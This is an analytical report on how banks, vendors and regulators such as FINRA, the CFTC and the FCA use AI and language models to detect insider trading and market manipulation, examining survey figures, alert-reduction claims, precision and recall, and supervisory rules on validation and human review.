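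MyComplianceOffice (MCO), a compliance software company, launched a surveillance product for prediction markets in October 2026. Cohen (2026) reports in *AI surveillance tool brings prediction markets under compliance watch* that the product extends MCO's monitoring of employees' personal trading to these markets and adds AI-assisted surveillance of messages on platforms such as Slack and Telegram. An investigator can see an employee's messages, trades, declared conflicts of interest and exposure to material non-public information (MNPI) in a single review. The software also categorizes bets, separating those on companies or securities from those on sports.

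MCO has not yet automated the hardest step, which is connecting a bet with a particular company or with an event such as a merger. Its director of product management, John Kearney, told Cohen that the company was "looking to get more into using AI" for this. For now, an investigator may have to work out that a bet on "a British food takeover" concerns Northmere and that Maya is advising on the bid.

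The difficulty of the task depends on each firm's policy. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs banned staff from betting on specific companies, elections, market performance, economic data and geopolitics, but allowed bets on sports and entertainment. The hedge fund firms Point72 and Balyasny banned all personal trading on these markets. The software only has to find bets under a complete ban, but under Goldman's policy it also has to classify them, which could be difficult for a contract on which company will sponsor a sports final. JPMorgan only asked employees to limit their participation in markets involving the bank, which leaves more to an investigator's judgement.

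All of these checks require the firm to know about the bet. StarCompliance, another vendor, has an arrangement with the prediction market Kalshi that lets employers see staff trades there. That arrangement would not reveal a bet that Tom placed for Maya, and MCO's message surveillance would not cover a private Telegram account the bank does not record. Kearney told Cohen that insider trading "drops hugely" once firms monitor employees' trades, but the article gives no figures for this. A firm could also see fewer suspicious trades because employees have moved them to accounts it cannot see.

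### From 900,000 alerts to 16,000

A report commissioned by Saifr, which sells compliance software, contains one of the few published figures on how language models affect alert volumes. A-Team Group interviewed executives at 16 firms for the report, including banks, brokers, asset managers and hedge funds. According to A-Team Insight's *New White Paper*, one firm cut its alerts on electronic communications from about 900,000 to 16,000 through "large language model tuning".

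This is a 98% reduction, but the firm can't know the system's recall unless it tested the alerts it stopped raising. If 900 of the original alerts were true, the new total could be 16,000 whether the system kept all 900, half of them, or only as many as a random selection would.

| True alerts kept, of 900 | Share of true alerts kept | Precision of the 16,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100% | 5.6% |
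| 450 | 50% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Only the last row would look like a clear failure to an analyst working through the new queue. In the second row, precision is 28 times what it was, so the analyst would see a great improvement even though the system discarded 450 true cases.

The other interviews provide a rough check. Most interviewees reported that more than 90% of their alerts were false, and some put the figure as high as 99%. If 99% of this firm's original alerts were false, 9,000 were true, and if the firm kept them all, 56% of the alerts in its new queue would be true. That would be far better than what the other firms described. The firm may have achieved it, but more than 99% of its original alerts may have been false, or it may have lost many true ones.

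A-Team Insight does not give the period these alert counts cover, and the workload depends on it. If the counts are yearly, then at three minutes an alert, 900,000 alerts would require about 26 full-time analysts, and 16,000 would take half of one analyst's time. If they are monthly, the workload would have fallen from over 300 full-time analysts to between five and six.

The firm could have checked a random sample of the 884,000 missing alerts. But even if it found no missed cases in a sample of 3,000, by the rule of three there could still be about 880 in total, nearly all of the 900 in the table. It could also have rerun old cases, which would be more informative. If analysts had previously escalated 300 of the alerts, the firm could count how many the new system still raised. If it raised 285, that would suggest it kept between about 92% and 97% of the alerts that analysts had considered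 serious. This test would still leave out cases that the old system never flagged or that analysts wrongly closed.

A report on a system of this kind would be much more useful if it gave:

- the period covered, and the number of messages monitored before and after the change
- what the firm changed, since removing newsletters or grouping the alerts from one conversation can lower the count without any better detection
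- the number of alerts that analysts escalated, and the number that led to a report to the regulator, before and after
- the share of previously escalated alerts that the new system still raises
- the size of the random sample of dismissed items, and how many true cases it contained
- recall on planted cases, separately for each type of misconduct and each language
- whether the people who checked the results knew what the model had decided.

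Grouping alone could explain a large fall in alerts. One interviewee said that on a chat platform "every time you hit the enter button, that's a message", so a lexicon may raise five alerts on a single exchange.

A good new system may raise more alerts than the old one. One respondent to the 2026 survey by 1LoD, the network of surveillance managers, said that better technology can increase detection and create more work for reviewers. A bank that judged its system only by how much it reduced alerts would count such a system as a failure.

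### 1LoD's 2026 survey

1LoD asked surveillance departments about their staff, coverage, technology and plans. The respondents were senior practitioners at major financial institutions, according to Behavox's *1LoD Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report Launch Party NYC* (2026). Behavox was the survey's lead sponsor, and MCO was a co-sponsor. Global Relay was also a sponsor, according to Clarke's *Surveillance at a crossroads* (2026) on Global Relay's website. All three companies sell surveillance software.

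1LoD does not say how many firms answered, but most of the percentages fit a sample of 27. For example, the answers on AI in trade surveillance were 44%, 52% and 4%, which would be 12, 14 and 1 of 27 firms.

The table shows how far firms had got with AI in each area. The last column covers what the industry calls holistic surveillance, which combines trades and communications.

| Stage of AI adoption (% of firms) | Written messages | Voice | Trades | Combined |
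|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully embedded | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot or full build | 70 | 68 | 56 | under 40 |
| Research | about 25 | about 25 | 44 | over 60 |

The trade surveillance figure in the middle row combines the 52% with a pilot and the 4% building a system for full use. The 8% and 9% in the top row probably represent two firms each. Even if the respondents were a random sample of banks, two firms out of 26 would be compatible with a true share between about 1% and 25%, and the zero for trade surveillance with a true share of up to about 10%.

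Banks have several reasons to start with messages and calls. Language models handle text better than numbers, as the tests on trading records suggest. Most firms also buy their message and call surveillance systems from vendors (74% for written messages and 71% for voice), so they can get AI as part of a product they already use. But 52% of trade surveillance systems are at least partly built in-house. A bank that adds AI to one of those has to change and revalidate its own models, and 37% of firms named validating complex language models as one of their main difficulties.

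Firms' answers about product features do not quite match their answers about adoption. Eleven percent said that their platform had AI-enhanced trade surveillance, but none had fully embedded AI in trade surveillance and only 4% were building it for full use. Some may have the feature but not have switched it on, or may only be piloting it. 1LoD also writes that large language models are "already old hat" at the leading banks, which use them to summarise alerts and draft case notes. Yet only 7% of firms reported having a generative AI assistant for analysts. Some staff may be using general tools such as Microsoft Copilot outside the surveillance platform, or only about two of the respondents may be leading banks.

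1LoD also found that adoption often depends on individuals' enthusiasm rather than a formal assessment of costs and results. This may help explain why firms have so few error rates to publish.

### Lexicons, satisfaction and data

Firms still use lexicons. In 1LoD's figures, the share of firms using more than 1,000 lexicons fell only from 56% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, a difference that one or two respondents could account for. The share using 501 to 1,000 fell from 18% to 11%. 1LoD's text says that the share using "between 501 and 1,000" fell from 74% to 63%, but its chart shows that the 63% includes firms using more than 1,000. The 74% also combines both groups, so the text should have said "more than 500".

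The number of lexicons is a poor measure of how much a firm relies on them. One bank told 1LoD that it was making each English lexicon available in eight core languages, which would turn 125 English lexicons into 1,000 without covering any new kind of misconduct. The share of firms covering five or fewer languages fell from 46% to 26% between the surveys, so some lexicon counts may have risen because of translation, even as firms added language models. One head of communications surveillance thought that banks were "probably using a bit of both".

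The share of firms satisfied with their trade surveillance fell from 43% to 37%, and the share dissatisfied rose from 9% to 19%, probably from two firms to five. For surveillance of written messages, 37% were satisfied and 52% partly satisfied, almost the same as two years earlier. For voice surveillance, the satisfied share rose from 26% to 48%, which 1LoD attributes to better transcription and translation. Even this increase could be due to chance if the number of satisfied firms rose from about six out of 23 to 13 out of 27.

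False positives remain the most common complaint, and 93% of firms call them a medium or high challenge. One head of trade surveillance said the industry was still trying to cut false positives from 99% of alerts to 95%, and doubted that this was worth much. If recall stayed the same, however, that change would shrink the review queue by 80%, because analysts would review 19 false alerts for each true one instead of 99.

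Firms described data problems that better models would not solve. When asked what most hindered their systems, 24% named data scattered across separate systems, 24% a lack of standard formats or identifiers, and 23% inconsistent or poor-quality data. One American surveillance head said it was difficult to assign calls and messages to the right person across every platform. If a trader's calls are stored under an old employee number, an AI agent collecting the trader's communications may miss them.

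This also limits attempts to combine trades and messages. Just under half of firms had linked none of their surveillance controls, and no bank in the survey had a working system that used trades and messages together to raise alerts. MCO's new product puts trades and messages together for an investigator to review, which is easier than automatically matching each trade to the message that explains it.

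### AI agents in first-level review

1LoD reports that some banks, mostly mid-sized, now buy managed services from vendors in which AI agents replace the analysts who do first-level review of alerts. It doesn't name the banks or say how many there are. An agent may also run a first quality check on its own analysis, and that check could repeat mistakes made in the analysis.

Other banks refuse to use an outside service to sort their alerts. The head of trade surveillance at a large American investment bank told 1LoD that the bank would "absolutely never" do so, because it would mean "a loss of control of a core process". This is an objection to outsourcing, not necessarily to AI, and the bank might accept an agent that it built and ran itself. The distinction matters in Europe, where the outsourcing rules would apply to the bought service.

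1LoD argues that having people oversee the agents makes little sense because it only moves the bottleneck, but that depends on how much people check. The global bank that estimated 650,000 alerts a year on electronic messages would need 32,500 hours to review them all at three minutes each. If an agent closed 90% of the alerts, and people reviewed the other 10% plus a random 2% of the closed ones, they would review 76,700 alerts in about 3,800 hours, a saving of 88%. The sample of 11,700 closed alerts would reveal frequent mistakes but might easily miss rare ones, so the bank would also need to plant test cases.

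Richard Littlechild, who heads secondary market oversight at the FCA, wrote in the foreword to 1LoD's report that he was keen to see new technology, including AI, but that it was "an enhancer, not a replacement" for human judgement. A bank that gives first-level review entirely to AI agents would therefore need to explain that decision to the FCA.

There is little sign yet that agents have replaced many people. About half of surveillance staff work in financial centres and 30% work offshore, almost the same as in 2024, although offshore teams do much of the first-level review of messages. One surveillance head said AI might be starting to have an effect but there were no big shifts in staffing yet. Over the next 12 months, 26% of firms expected to reduce surveillance staff and another 26% expected to increase it. Those expecting cuts were almost all global institutions that had already invested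 heavily in technology.

### Why the surveys give different answers

In 1LoD's *The 2024 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2024), 74% of respondents already used large language models for market-abuse surveillance or planned to within 12 months. Two years later, 8% had fully embedded AI in the surveillance of written messages. The difference does not show that most of the plans failed, because a bank that began a pilot in early 2025 as planned could still be piloting in 2026. The 74% also combines current users with planners and covers any use of a language model, including summarising alerts.

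Changes between the two surveys may also reflect a different set of respondents rather than changes in what banks do. RegTech Analyst reports that more than 30 leading global banks contributed to the 2024 report, but the percentages suggest that only about 18 to 23 answered each question. 1LoD does not say how many of the 2024 banks took part again in 2026.

The compliance software company eflow found much higher adoption in its own 2026 survey of 300 senior compliance decision-makers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region. *AI seen as new risk as firms lag on surveillance plans* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 16% had fully deployed AI in trade surveillance, 31% were introducing it in specific areas and 24% planned to do so within 12 to 24 months. The remaining 29% either had no formal strategy or did not plan to use AI. This category does not separate firms that tested AI and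 rejected it from firms that have not yet considered it.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between eflow's 16% and 1LoD's zero. If 16% of the banks 1LoD could have asked had fully deployed AI, a random sample of 27 would have less than a 1% chance of including none of them. The surveys probably reached different kinds of firm and asked different questions. A small broker that switches on an AI feature in its only surveillance product might reasonably tell eflow that it has "fully deployed" AI. A global bank with separate models for dozens of products could use AI for several of those products and still not choose 1LoD's top category, which required AI to be "fully embedded" in how the department was meant to operate.

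"AI" can mean a language model, an older machine-learning model or an agent. 1LoD notes that many trade-surveillance models already include sophisticated machine learning, yet none of its respondents reported fully embedded AI in trade surveillance. Some of eflow's respondents may have counted such models as AI. FinTech Global's *AI surge set to reshape compliance risks, report finds* (2026), another account of the eflow survey, describes AI being "fully deployed" without specifying which kind.

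Definitions of a false positive seem to vary just as much. In *The trade surveillance revolution*, a study of 20 institutions by the vendor Eventus and the research firm Datos Insights, 70% of firms had false-positive rates above 25%. At the other 30%, then, at least three in four alerts were correct, which is hard to reconcile with the rates of over 90% that A-Team Group heard in its interviews. Eventus studied trade surveillance and A-Team Group studied electronic communications, but this may not fully explain the gap, because 1LoD's respondent who spoke of 99% also worked in trade surveillance. Perhaps some firms count an alert as correct whenever the trade matches the rule, even if the trader did nothing wrong.

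Sponsorship does not necessarily make adoption look higher, because a vendor can use high adoption to suggest that a bank is falling behind or low adoption to suggest that it needs help. 1LoD's question about product features suited its sponsors better, because respondents could say only that they had a feature, wanted it, or neither had nor required it. The 89% of firms that "want" AI-enhanced trade surveillance may include some that would buy it only after seeing evidence that it works.

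Companies also make mistakes when they summarise the results. MCO (2026) states on its website that 67% of firms rate their surveillance of market abuse across several products as "developing" or "basic", and that 82% plan sustained or targeted investment in monitoring electronic communications. 1LoD's report gives 82% for the first figure and 67% for the second. The report's list of key findings says that 67% of banks find monitoring multiple communication channels a major challenge, whereas its main text says that two thirds consider it a low one.

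Self-selection could bias the figures in either direction. Surveillance managers who are enthusiastic about AI may be more willing to respond, which would make adoption look higher. Banks that have automated most of their review might prefer not to discuss it while a regulator is examining their controls, which would make adoption look lower. A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking each firm how many alerts it raised last month and how many of them a language model scored, summarised or closed without a person reading them.

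## How regulators and exchanges use AI in their own surveillance

Regulators and exchanges also run their own surveillance, using different data from a bank's. A regulator can see orders from many firms and exchanges but has few private messages. The AI that regulators have used longest analyzes trading records and is not a language model. Their language models mostly handle documents, and in late 2026 several agencies' plans for broader uses were still pilots or proposals.

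### What a regulator can see

Suppose a trader wants a better price for 2,000 shares. He places a genuine sell order on exchange A through one broker. He then places buy orders for 40,000 shares on exchange B through a second broker, waits for the price to rise, sells his 2,000 shares and cancels the buy orders. Exchange A has a record of an ordinary sale, and exchange B has a record of cancelled orders without the sale that would explain them. Each broker also has a record of only the orders it handled.

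FINRA monitors trading across markets for 26 self-regulatory organisations, which run 35 stock and options exchanges, as its chief executive, Robert Cook, explained in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, such as an exchange, that polices its own members. FINRA's models for detecting manipulation use the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the national database of orders and trades.

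Market-wide data also helps regulators detect insider trading. If Tom had split his purchase with a friend at another broker to stay below the alert limit, a regulator with both brokers' records could still find two unusual purchases of Northmere on the same Monday. But it would also find everyone else who bought the shares that day, and the trades would not show that Tom and his friend know each other.

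Even a regulator's data has gaps. In the United States the CFTC oversees futures, so a trader who moves share prices to profit on futures leaves evidence with two sets of authorities. Some trading also takes place outside the markets a regulator supervises. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, raised this problem in a draft speech for 22 October 2026, citing decentralised finance, weekend price-setting and new markets developing alongside conventional ones.

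The largest gap is in private messages, most of which a regulator does not have until it asks for them. Maya's bank records her work messages, but the FCA would need a reason to look at the Northmere deal team before it could request the relevant ones.

### FINRA's deep-learning models

By January 2022, FINRA had moved most of its manipulation surveillance from rules to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Susan Tibbs, who ran the manipulation group, and C.K. Chow, who led the data scientists, described the project in a FINRA podcast, *Deep Learning* (2022). They replaced 11 rule-based detectors with eight neural networks. Tibbs's group looks for wash trades, marking the close, spoofing and similar schemes. The project they described did not cover insider trading.

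Chow's team arranges the market data so that a person could recognise the suspicious pattern in a chart, because neural networks are good at recognising images. For spoofing, the chart might show a block of buy orders that appears just before a sale and vanishes just after it. The network passes the data through layers of simple calculations, using weights it learned from examples, and predicts whether the activity is "of regulatory interest". Staff use the same charts to review everything the networks flag. FINRA investigates cases that look serious, or refers them to the SEC or another agency if it lacks jurisdiction.

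Chow argued that people can write rules of only limited complexity, and that fixed conditions become less useful when markets are volatile or traders change their behaviour. A neural network can detect combinations of signs that nobody wrote down, but FINRA gave up some certainty by using one. A tester can read a rule's code and confirm that it checks the right conditions, but a network has no list of conditions to read, so FINRA needed new procedures to decide whether a model was good enough to use and whether it was still working months later.

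Training examples were also scarce for some kinds of manipulation, so Chow's team had to search for more or construct them. Constructed examples carry the same risk as the synthetic scenarios in ReguBench. Chow acknowledged that the first version of every model was imperfect but expected the models to improve as FINRA collected more labels.

Early CAT submissions varied too much to train on, so the team trained the networks on older data and moved them to CAT later. The outputs changed after the move, and the team had to adjust the models. A bank that replaces its trading platform or changes how it records cancelled orders could have the same problem, even if it leaves its detector unchanged.

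At FINRA, reviewers discuss the networks' results with the data scientists, who add or remove examples and retrain the model. The networks do not retrain themselves, and Tibbs did not expect FINRA ever to automate this. Examples also come from firms, exchanges and other regulators that have noticed something odd, and these can include schemes that the models missed. Under the old system, staff had to work out how to change a rule to catch each new scheme. Now they can add the scheme to the training data.

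FINRA processed over 200 billion market events a day in 2022, compared with 22 million orders a day on Coinbase. A language model would therefore be even less practical for this first pass at FINRA than at Coinbase.

### FINRA's language models

According to Cook, FINRA began using language models more recently, drawing on its experience with AI in market surveillance. It released its internal chat tool, FILLIP, to selected departments in autumn 2024 and to all staff in May 2025. By October 2025, about 40% of employees were using it each week. They use it to summarise and compare documents, edit drafts, review the risks of member firms, and analyse data on investment funds before examining how firms sell them.

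Nothing in Cook's account suggests that FILLIP detects manipulation. The 40% figure is also a poor measure of the tool's role in investigations, because it counts an employee who used it to tidy up a memo the same as one who used it to assess a broker.

FINRA uses a language model for a task closer to surveillance, summarising and analysing the more than 10,000 investor complaints it receives each year so that investigators can respond faster. Some complaints may contain the first sign of a pump-and-dump, such as a stranger's tip about a little-known share. An investigator who reads only the summary would miss the share's name if the model left it out. But complaints average only about 40 per working day, so FINRA could have staff check many of the summaries against the originals.

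Cook estimated that generative AI tools, including some that FINRA was still developing, would save "many thousands of hours" a year.

### The CFTC and Nasdaq's platform

The CFTC had less automation to build on. According to Markets Media, it adopted Nasdaq's Market Surveillance platform in August 2025. Its acting chairman, Caroline Pham, said the platform would provide automated alerts and cross-market analytics "for the first time". Automated alerts do not necessarily use AI, since a threshold rule can also produce them.

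Nasdaq's surveillance platform covers more than 50 exchanges and 20 regulators, according to The TRADE's *CFTC and Nasdaq partner to provide advanced surveillance capabilities*. Nasdaq has also announced AI features for the platform. Shared software lets a small regulator use tools that it could not build alone, but it may also cause many markets to miss the same misconduct unless each customer tests the alerts on its own data.

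Michael Selig, the CFTC's current chairman, has described further plans. PYMNTS's *CFTC Deploys AI Tools to Modernize Market Surveillance*, from April 2026, describes a plan to use AI to review registration applications and monitor trading, although its headline suggests a finished system. The agency was also training staff to use Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. In testimony that month, Selig spoke of "new tools, from AI to automation and other surveillance systems that we're building out", according to FedScoop. On 20 October, he was still describing AI that the agency was building, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

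Selig's critics worry about staffing at the CFTC. A Democratic lawmaker from Minnesota said the agency's staff had shrunk by 20% since the end of fiscal 2024, while Selig said the agency was running more efficiently than ever. If software raises more alerts while fewer people review them, the agency could detect more suspicious trades without investigating more of them.

Suspicious trades can also go unpursued after an agency's analysts have spotted them. *What The Heck Is Going On At The CFTC?* (Gouker, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report about suspiciously timed oil trades shortly before an announcement by President Trump. CFTC analysts referred the trades to the enforcement division because of their timing and the identity of the traders. According to Bloomberg, staff were then told to retract their analysis. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but if its account is right, a better detector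 would not have helped.

### The FCA's plans for agents

In June 2026, Rathi said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. He said the FCA receives a billion rows of data a day. On 19 October, the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" and automate more of its supervision, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

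Rathi's draft speech three days later was more specific. Agents could review cases, combine intelligence with the returns that firms file, and flag gaps or worrying details to staff. Human specialists would still judge possible AI-driven manipulation. The draft contained no timetable, as EconoTimes noted, so it is evidence of the FCA's plans rather than of systems already in use.

Agents would probably be more useful for the FCA's documents than for its billion daily rows of data. The FCA received about 15 STORs per working day in 2025, few enough for a language model to read in full. Given the broker's report on Tom, an agent could look for other reports about Northmere and notice that a second broker had reported a purchase on the same day. It could then list missing information, such as the names of the people who worked on the bid.

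The FCA has also tried AI on trading data. In 2024 it ran the Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint, where firms and technologists explored how machine learning could detect manipulation across several trading venues, according to A-Team Insight. In November 2025 its market oversight division pledged to use "responsible" AI models to detect complex patterns of abuse (Bulusu, 2025, *UK FCA pledges to deploy 'responsible AI' to fight market abuse*). However, the FCA said in its speech *Composing the future* that technology "cannot replace the judgement and insight at the heart of our craft".

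### ESMA and other authorities

In the European Union, national regulators handle most market-abuse cases, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates them. ESMA's *Annual Work Programme 2026* (2025) mentions "exploring" AI tools to detect anomalies and prevent market abuse. It also includes a new data platform and studies on centralising data. Centralising the data first would help, because a detector that receives only one country's trades cannot connect them with trades in another.

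A blog post by S&P Global (2026), which draws on ESMA's data quality report, describes two projects that ESMA had begun by August 2026. The first was a pilot of an AI agent that reviews the methods of credit rating agencies, which has little to do with insider trading or manipulation. The second, a trial of market-abuse monitoring with national regulators, was in its final stages. A trial can show that a method works on selected data, but it does not mean that ESMA was using the method every day.

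France's markets regulator, the AMF (2026), reports that it already uses AI to improve fraud detection and market surveillance and to automate the analysis of regulatory documents. Language models are well suited to document analysis, while market surveillance probably relies more on numerical models.

Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that, by December 2026, agencies were using AI to monitor "exposures and communication". The article covers authorities in the United States, Europe and Asia, including Singapore. Among them are ESMA and the National Futures Association, which oversees American derivatives firms. Monitoring exposures means tracking how much a firm stands to lose, mostly using numerical data. Monitoring communications could involve anything from advertisements to recorded chats. A regulator would need access to chats to find a message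 like Maya's, and a tool that checks advertisements would need quite different tests from one that reads chats.

Bulusu (2026) reported in *IOSCO report highlights increased adoption of AI by regulators* that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators worldwide, found that authorities increasingly want to build AI and other technology into their supervision. But officials at six supervisory authorities, interviewed for research by S&P Global between December 2025 and March 2026, described obstacles including limited data, a shortage of skilled staff and inadequate computing infrastructure.

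### When the regulator gets the messages

Language models become more useful once a regulator has narrowed its search. Suppose the FCA asks Maya's bank for the 2,000 messages she sent in the month before the bid, and two of them concern the tip. The base rate is then 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 across the invented bank's daily messages. The bank's first model, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would on average flag 1.8 of the two relevant messages and about 20 innocent ones. Its precision would be about 8% instead of 0.18%. At three minutes a message, an investigator could read the flagged messages in just over an hour, instead of spending 100 hours on all 2,000.

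In practice, the false-positive rate would probably be higher, because Maya writes about Northmere all day as part of her job. Missing either message could also cause the case to fail. An investigator might therefore use the model to decide which messages to read first and still read the rest, so that a miss by the model would only delay finding the message.

The investigator can also give the model facts that the bank's system lacked. If the prompt says that Maya's brother Tom bought Northmere shares on Monday, "I'd sort out that Northmere thing before Thursday" looks much more like a tip. But the same facts could lead the model to treat an innocent message about Tom's birthday as code. Investigators could check for this by having someone who doesn't know the suspect's name read the messages the model rates most incriminating.

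Without asking firms for private messages, regulators can use complaints, STORs, and public websites and social media, where people promote shares in pump-and-dump schemes. A-Team Insight reports that the FCA's Advanced Analytics Unit already collects material from websites and social media to find likely scam sites and decide which to examine first. These sources are unlikely to contain a private tip between siblings, so a regulator's language models can help more with public deception than with finding an insider like Maya in the first place.

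### Figures without error rates

None of these regulators appears to have published precision or recall for its AI surveillance. FINRA has published the number of market events it processes, the number of rules it replaced and the share of staff who use FILLIP. The FCA's billion rows measure how much data it has, but a system could process all of that data and still miss most manipulation.

Regulators have some reason for secrecy, since traders could exploit a detailed list of the schemes a model misses. An overall performance figure would reveal much less. Staff at FINRA review everything its deep-learning models flag, so FINRA could publish the share of alerts that led to an investigation or a referral. That share would only roughly measure precision, because some investigations clear the trader.

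Recall would be harder to estimate, but FINRA could use the examples that exchanges, firms and other regulators send. Before adding them to the training data, it could count how many its models had already flagged. The result would probably overstate recall, because it would count only cases that somebody had noticed.

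## What supervisors require of explanation, validation and human review

Supervisors ask firms, mostly in general terms, to keep records, test their surveillance systems and involve people. None of the main supervisory texts sets a minimum recall or precision for these systems. Some of the texts are law, and others are guidance or officials' remarks, which are not binding but would be unwise to ignore.

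### What the law requires

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2016/957 requires an "appropriate level of human analysis" but does not specify how many alerts a person must read. A firm could argue that it meets this standard if its staff investigate every alert that a model passes on and regularly sample the alerts that the model closes. That argument would be much harder to make if the firm let an AI agent do everything from detection to the decision not to report.

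If a broker decides not to report a client, the FCA can ask for its recorded reasons, and "the model gave him a score of 0.3" is a poor answer. But the broker does not have to explain how the model calculated the score. The regulation comes closest to requiring that in its rules on outsourced alert systems.

FINRA members must also follow Rule 3110. A model can plausibly help them choose which messages to review based on risk. It is less clear that the model's own reading could count as the review, since software cannot hold a registered principal's licence.

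### FINRA's advice on generative AI

In June 2024, FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its existing rules apply to generative AI. For example, a firm that uses generative AI to review electronic correspondence should have procedures covering model risk, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA stated that neither the notice nor its later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, created new requirements.

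FINRA used softer wording in its 2026 oversight report. The report's section on generative AI, *GenAI*, says a firm's procedures "may consider the integrity, reliability and accuracy of the AI model". It suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors and bias. FINRA also warns that an AI agent's many steps can make its results hard to trace, and suggests that firms decide where people should oversee an agent and how to record its actions.

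FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms now tell FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The suggested safeguards for AI agents include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems that trade, make payments or change accounts. An agent that reviews alerts could work within these limits because it needs to read trading records but not place orders. The safeguards do not specify whether it may close an alert on its own.

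Firms have practical reasons to follow this advice. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FINRA's 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that the regulator's 2026 report creates no new obligations, but the law firm expects FINRA's examiners to concentrate on the areas the report covers. FINRA's recurring criticisms of firms' surveillance for manipulation concern more basic problems: poorly tuned alerts, too little review across products and customers, and weak documentation. A language model could help with the documentation, but a firm would still have to tune its alerts.

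### American guidance on model risk

American banks based their model validation on 2011 guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, until three federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance still covers testing, validation and monitoring. Validation includes checking a model's conceptual soundness (whether the method suits its purpose) and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. This comparison is difficult in surveillance because a bank rarely learns the outcome of a case it missed.

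The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The accounting firm KPMG notes that they may still criticize a bank if poor risk management contributes to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". An opinion article in American Banker criticized the exclusion for leaving bankers to work out many of the problems themselves. A footnote in the guidance, quoted in *SR 26-2 lands* by the AI vendor Roval AI, tells banks to use their own risk management practices to choose controls for whatever it does not cover. The regulators promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future" but do not appear to have issued it by early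 December.

In November the OCC filled part of the gap for its own examiners with *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and that the April guidance applies to the rest.

A single surveillance pipeline can therefore fall under several regimes. The April guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes fixed rules that have no such basis. A simple lexicon would probably not count as a model, but a trained classifier that scores messages probably would. The generative model that reviews the classifier's alerts would come under the November framework. A bank that validated each part separately could follow all the guidance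 and still not know how many true cases the whole pipeline catches.

The OCC suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. For instance, a basic rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By this reasoning, a small classifier that closes alerts automatically deserves stricter controls than a large model that drafts notes for an analyst. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists reversibility among the factors a bank might consider. A bank can reopen a closed alert, but it seldom has a reason to.

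According to Morrison Foerster, the framework sets no new expectations for banks. But PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations.

### The FCA's fundamentals and JPMorgan's missing trades

Richard Littlechild's remark that technology is "an enhancer, not a replacement" comes from a foreword to 1LoD's survey and is not a rule. He gave no test for deciding when a firm has replaced too much human judgement.

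He was much firmer about what he called the fundamentals. The FCA expects every firm to have a detailed assessment of its market-abuse risks, controls matched to those risks, a list of the venues where it trades, and strong data governance. He wrote that the FCA will consider regulatory action where these are missing.

JPMorgan incurred about $448 million in penalties in 2024 because of gaps in its trade surveillance data. In March, the OCC fined JPMorgan's main bank $250 million, and the Federal Reserve fined the bank's parent company about $98 million. The OCC found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. In May, the CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty on the group's securities arm but credited $100 million for the earlier fines.

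The CFTC's case centred on one American exchange, from which billions of order messages had not reached JPMorgan's surveillance system between 2014 and 2021. More than 99% of them came from three algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange. The bank had assumed that data straight from an exchange did not need the usual checks. JPMorgan said its review of the missing data had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market, so the penalties did not depend on any missed case of abuse.

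By contrast, an FCA newsletter described a coding mistake that made one firm's corporate-bond model ineffective, but did not name the firm. Two cases do not establish how regulators punish each kind of failure, and JPMorgan's gap was far larger. But missing data is easier to prove, because a regulator can compare the exchange's records with the firm's. To prove that a model is too weak, the regulator needs to know what the model should have caught.

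Missing data also limits what a better model can achieve. If misconduct is spread evenly across a bank's trading, the share of cases caught is the share of trading monitored multiplied by the model's recall. A model with 90% recall that receives 60% of the trades therefore catches 54% of cases, fewer than the 70% caught by a model with 70% recall that receives all of them.

Many banks could have similar gaps. In 1LoD's survey, 52% of firms monitored more than 50 trading venues, and a large global bank may use several hundred. One head of trade surveillance said that after all the work on coverage there should be no more surprises, "and yet they still keep coming". A bank can check for gaps without AI by comparing the number of orders it sent to each venue each day with the number that reached the surveillance system.

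### Four kinds of explanation

Supervisors, vendors and analysts may mean different things by an "explanation" of an alert. Four kinds of explanation are common, and each needs a different check.

The simplest explanation is a quotation of the passage that triggered the alert. For Maya, the system would show "If I were you I'd sort out that Northmere thing before Thursday". Ordinary software can confirm that these exact words appear in the original message, which catches invented quotations. But the analyst cannot see from the quotation alone why the words matter, because that depends on facts about the deal that are not in the message.

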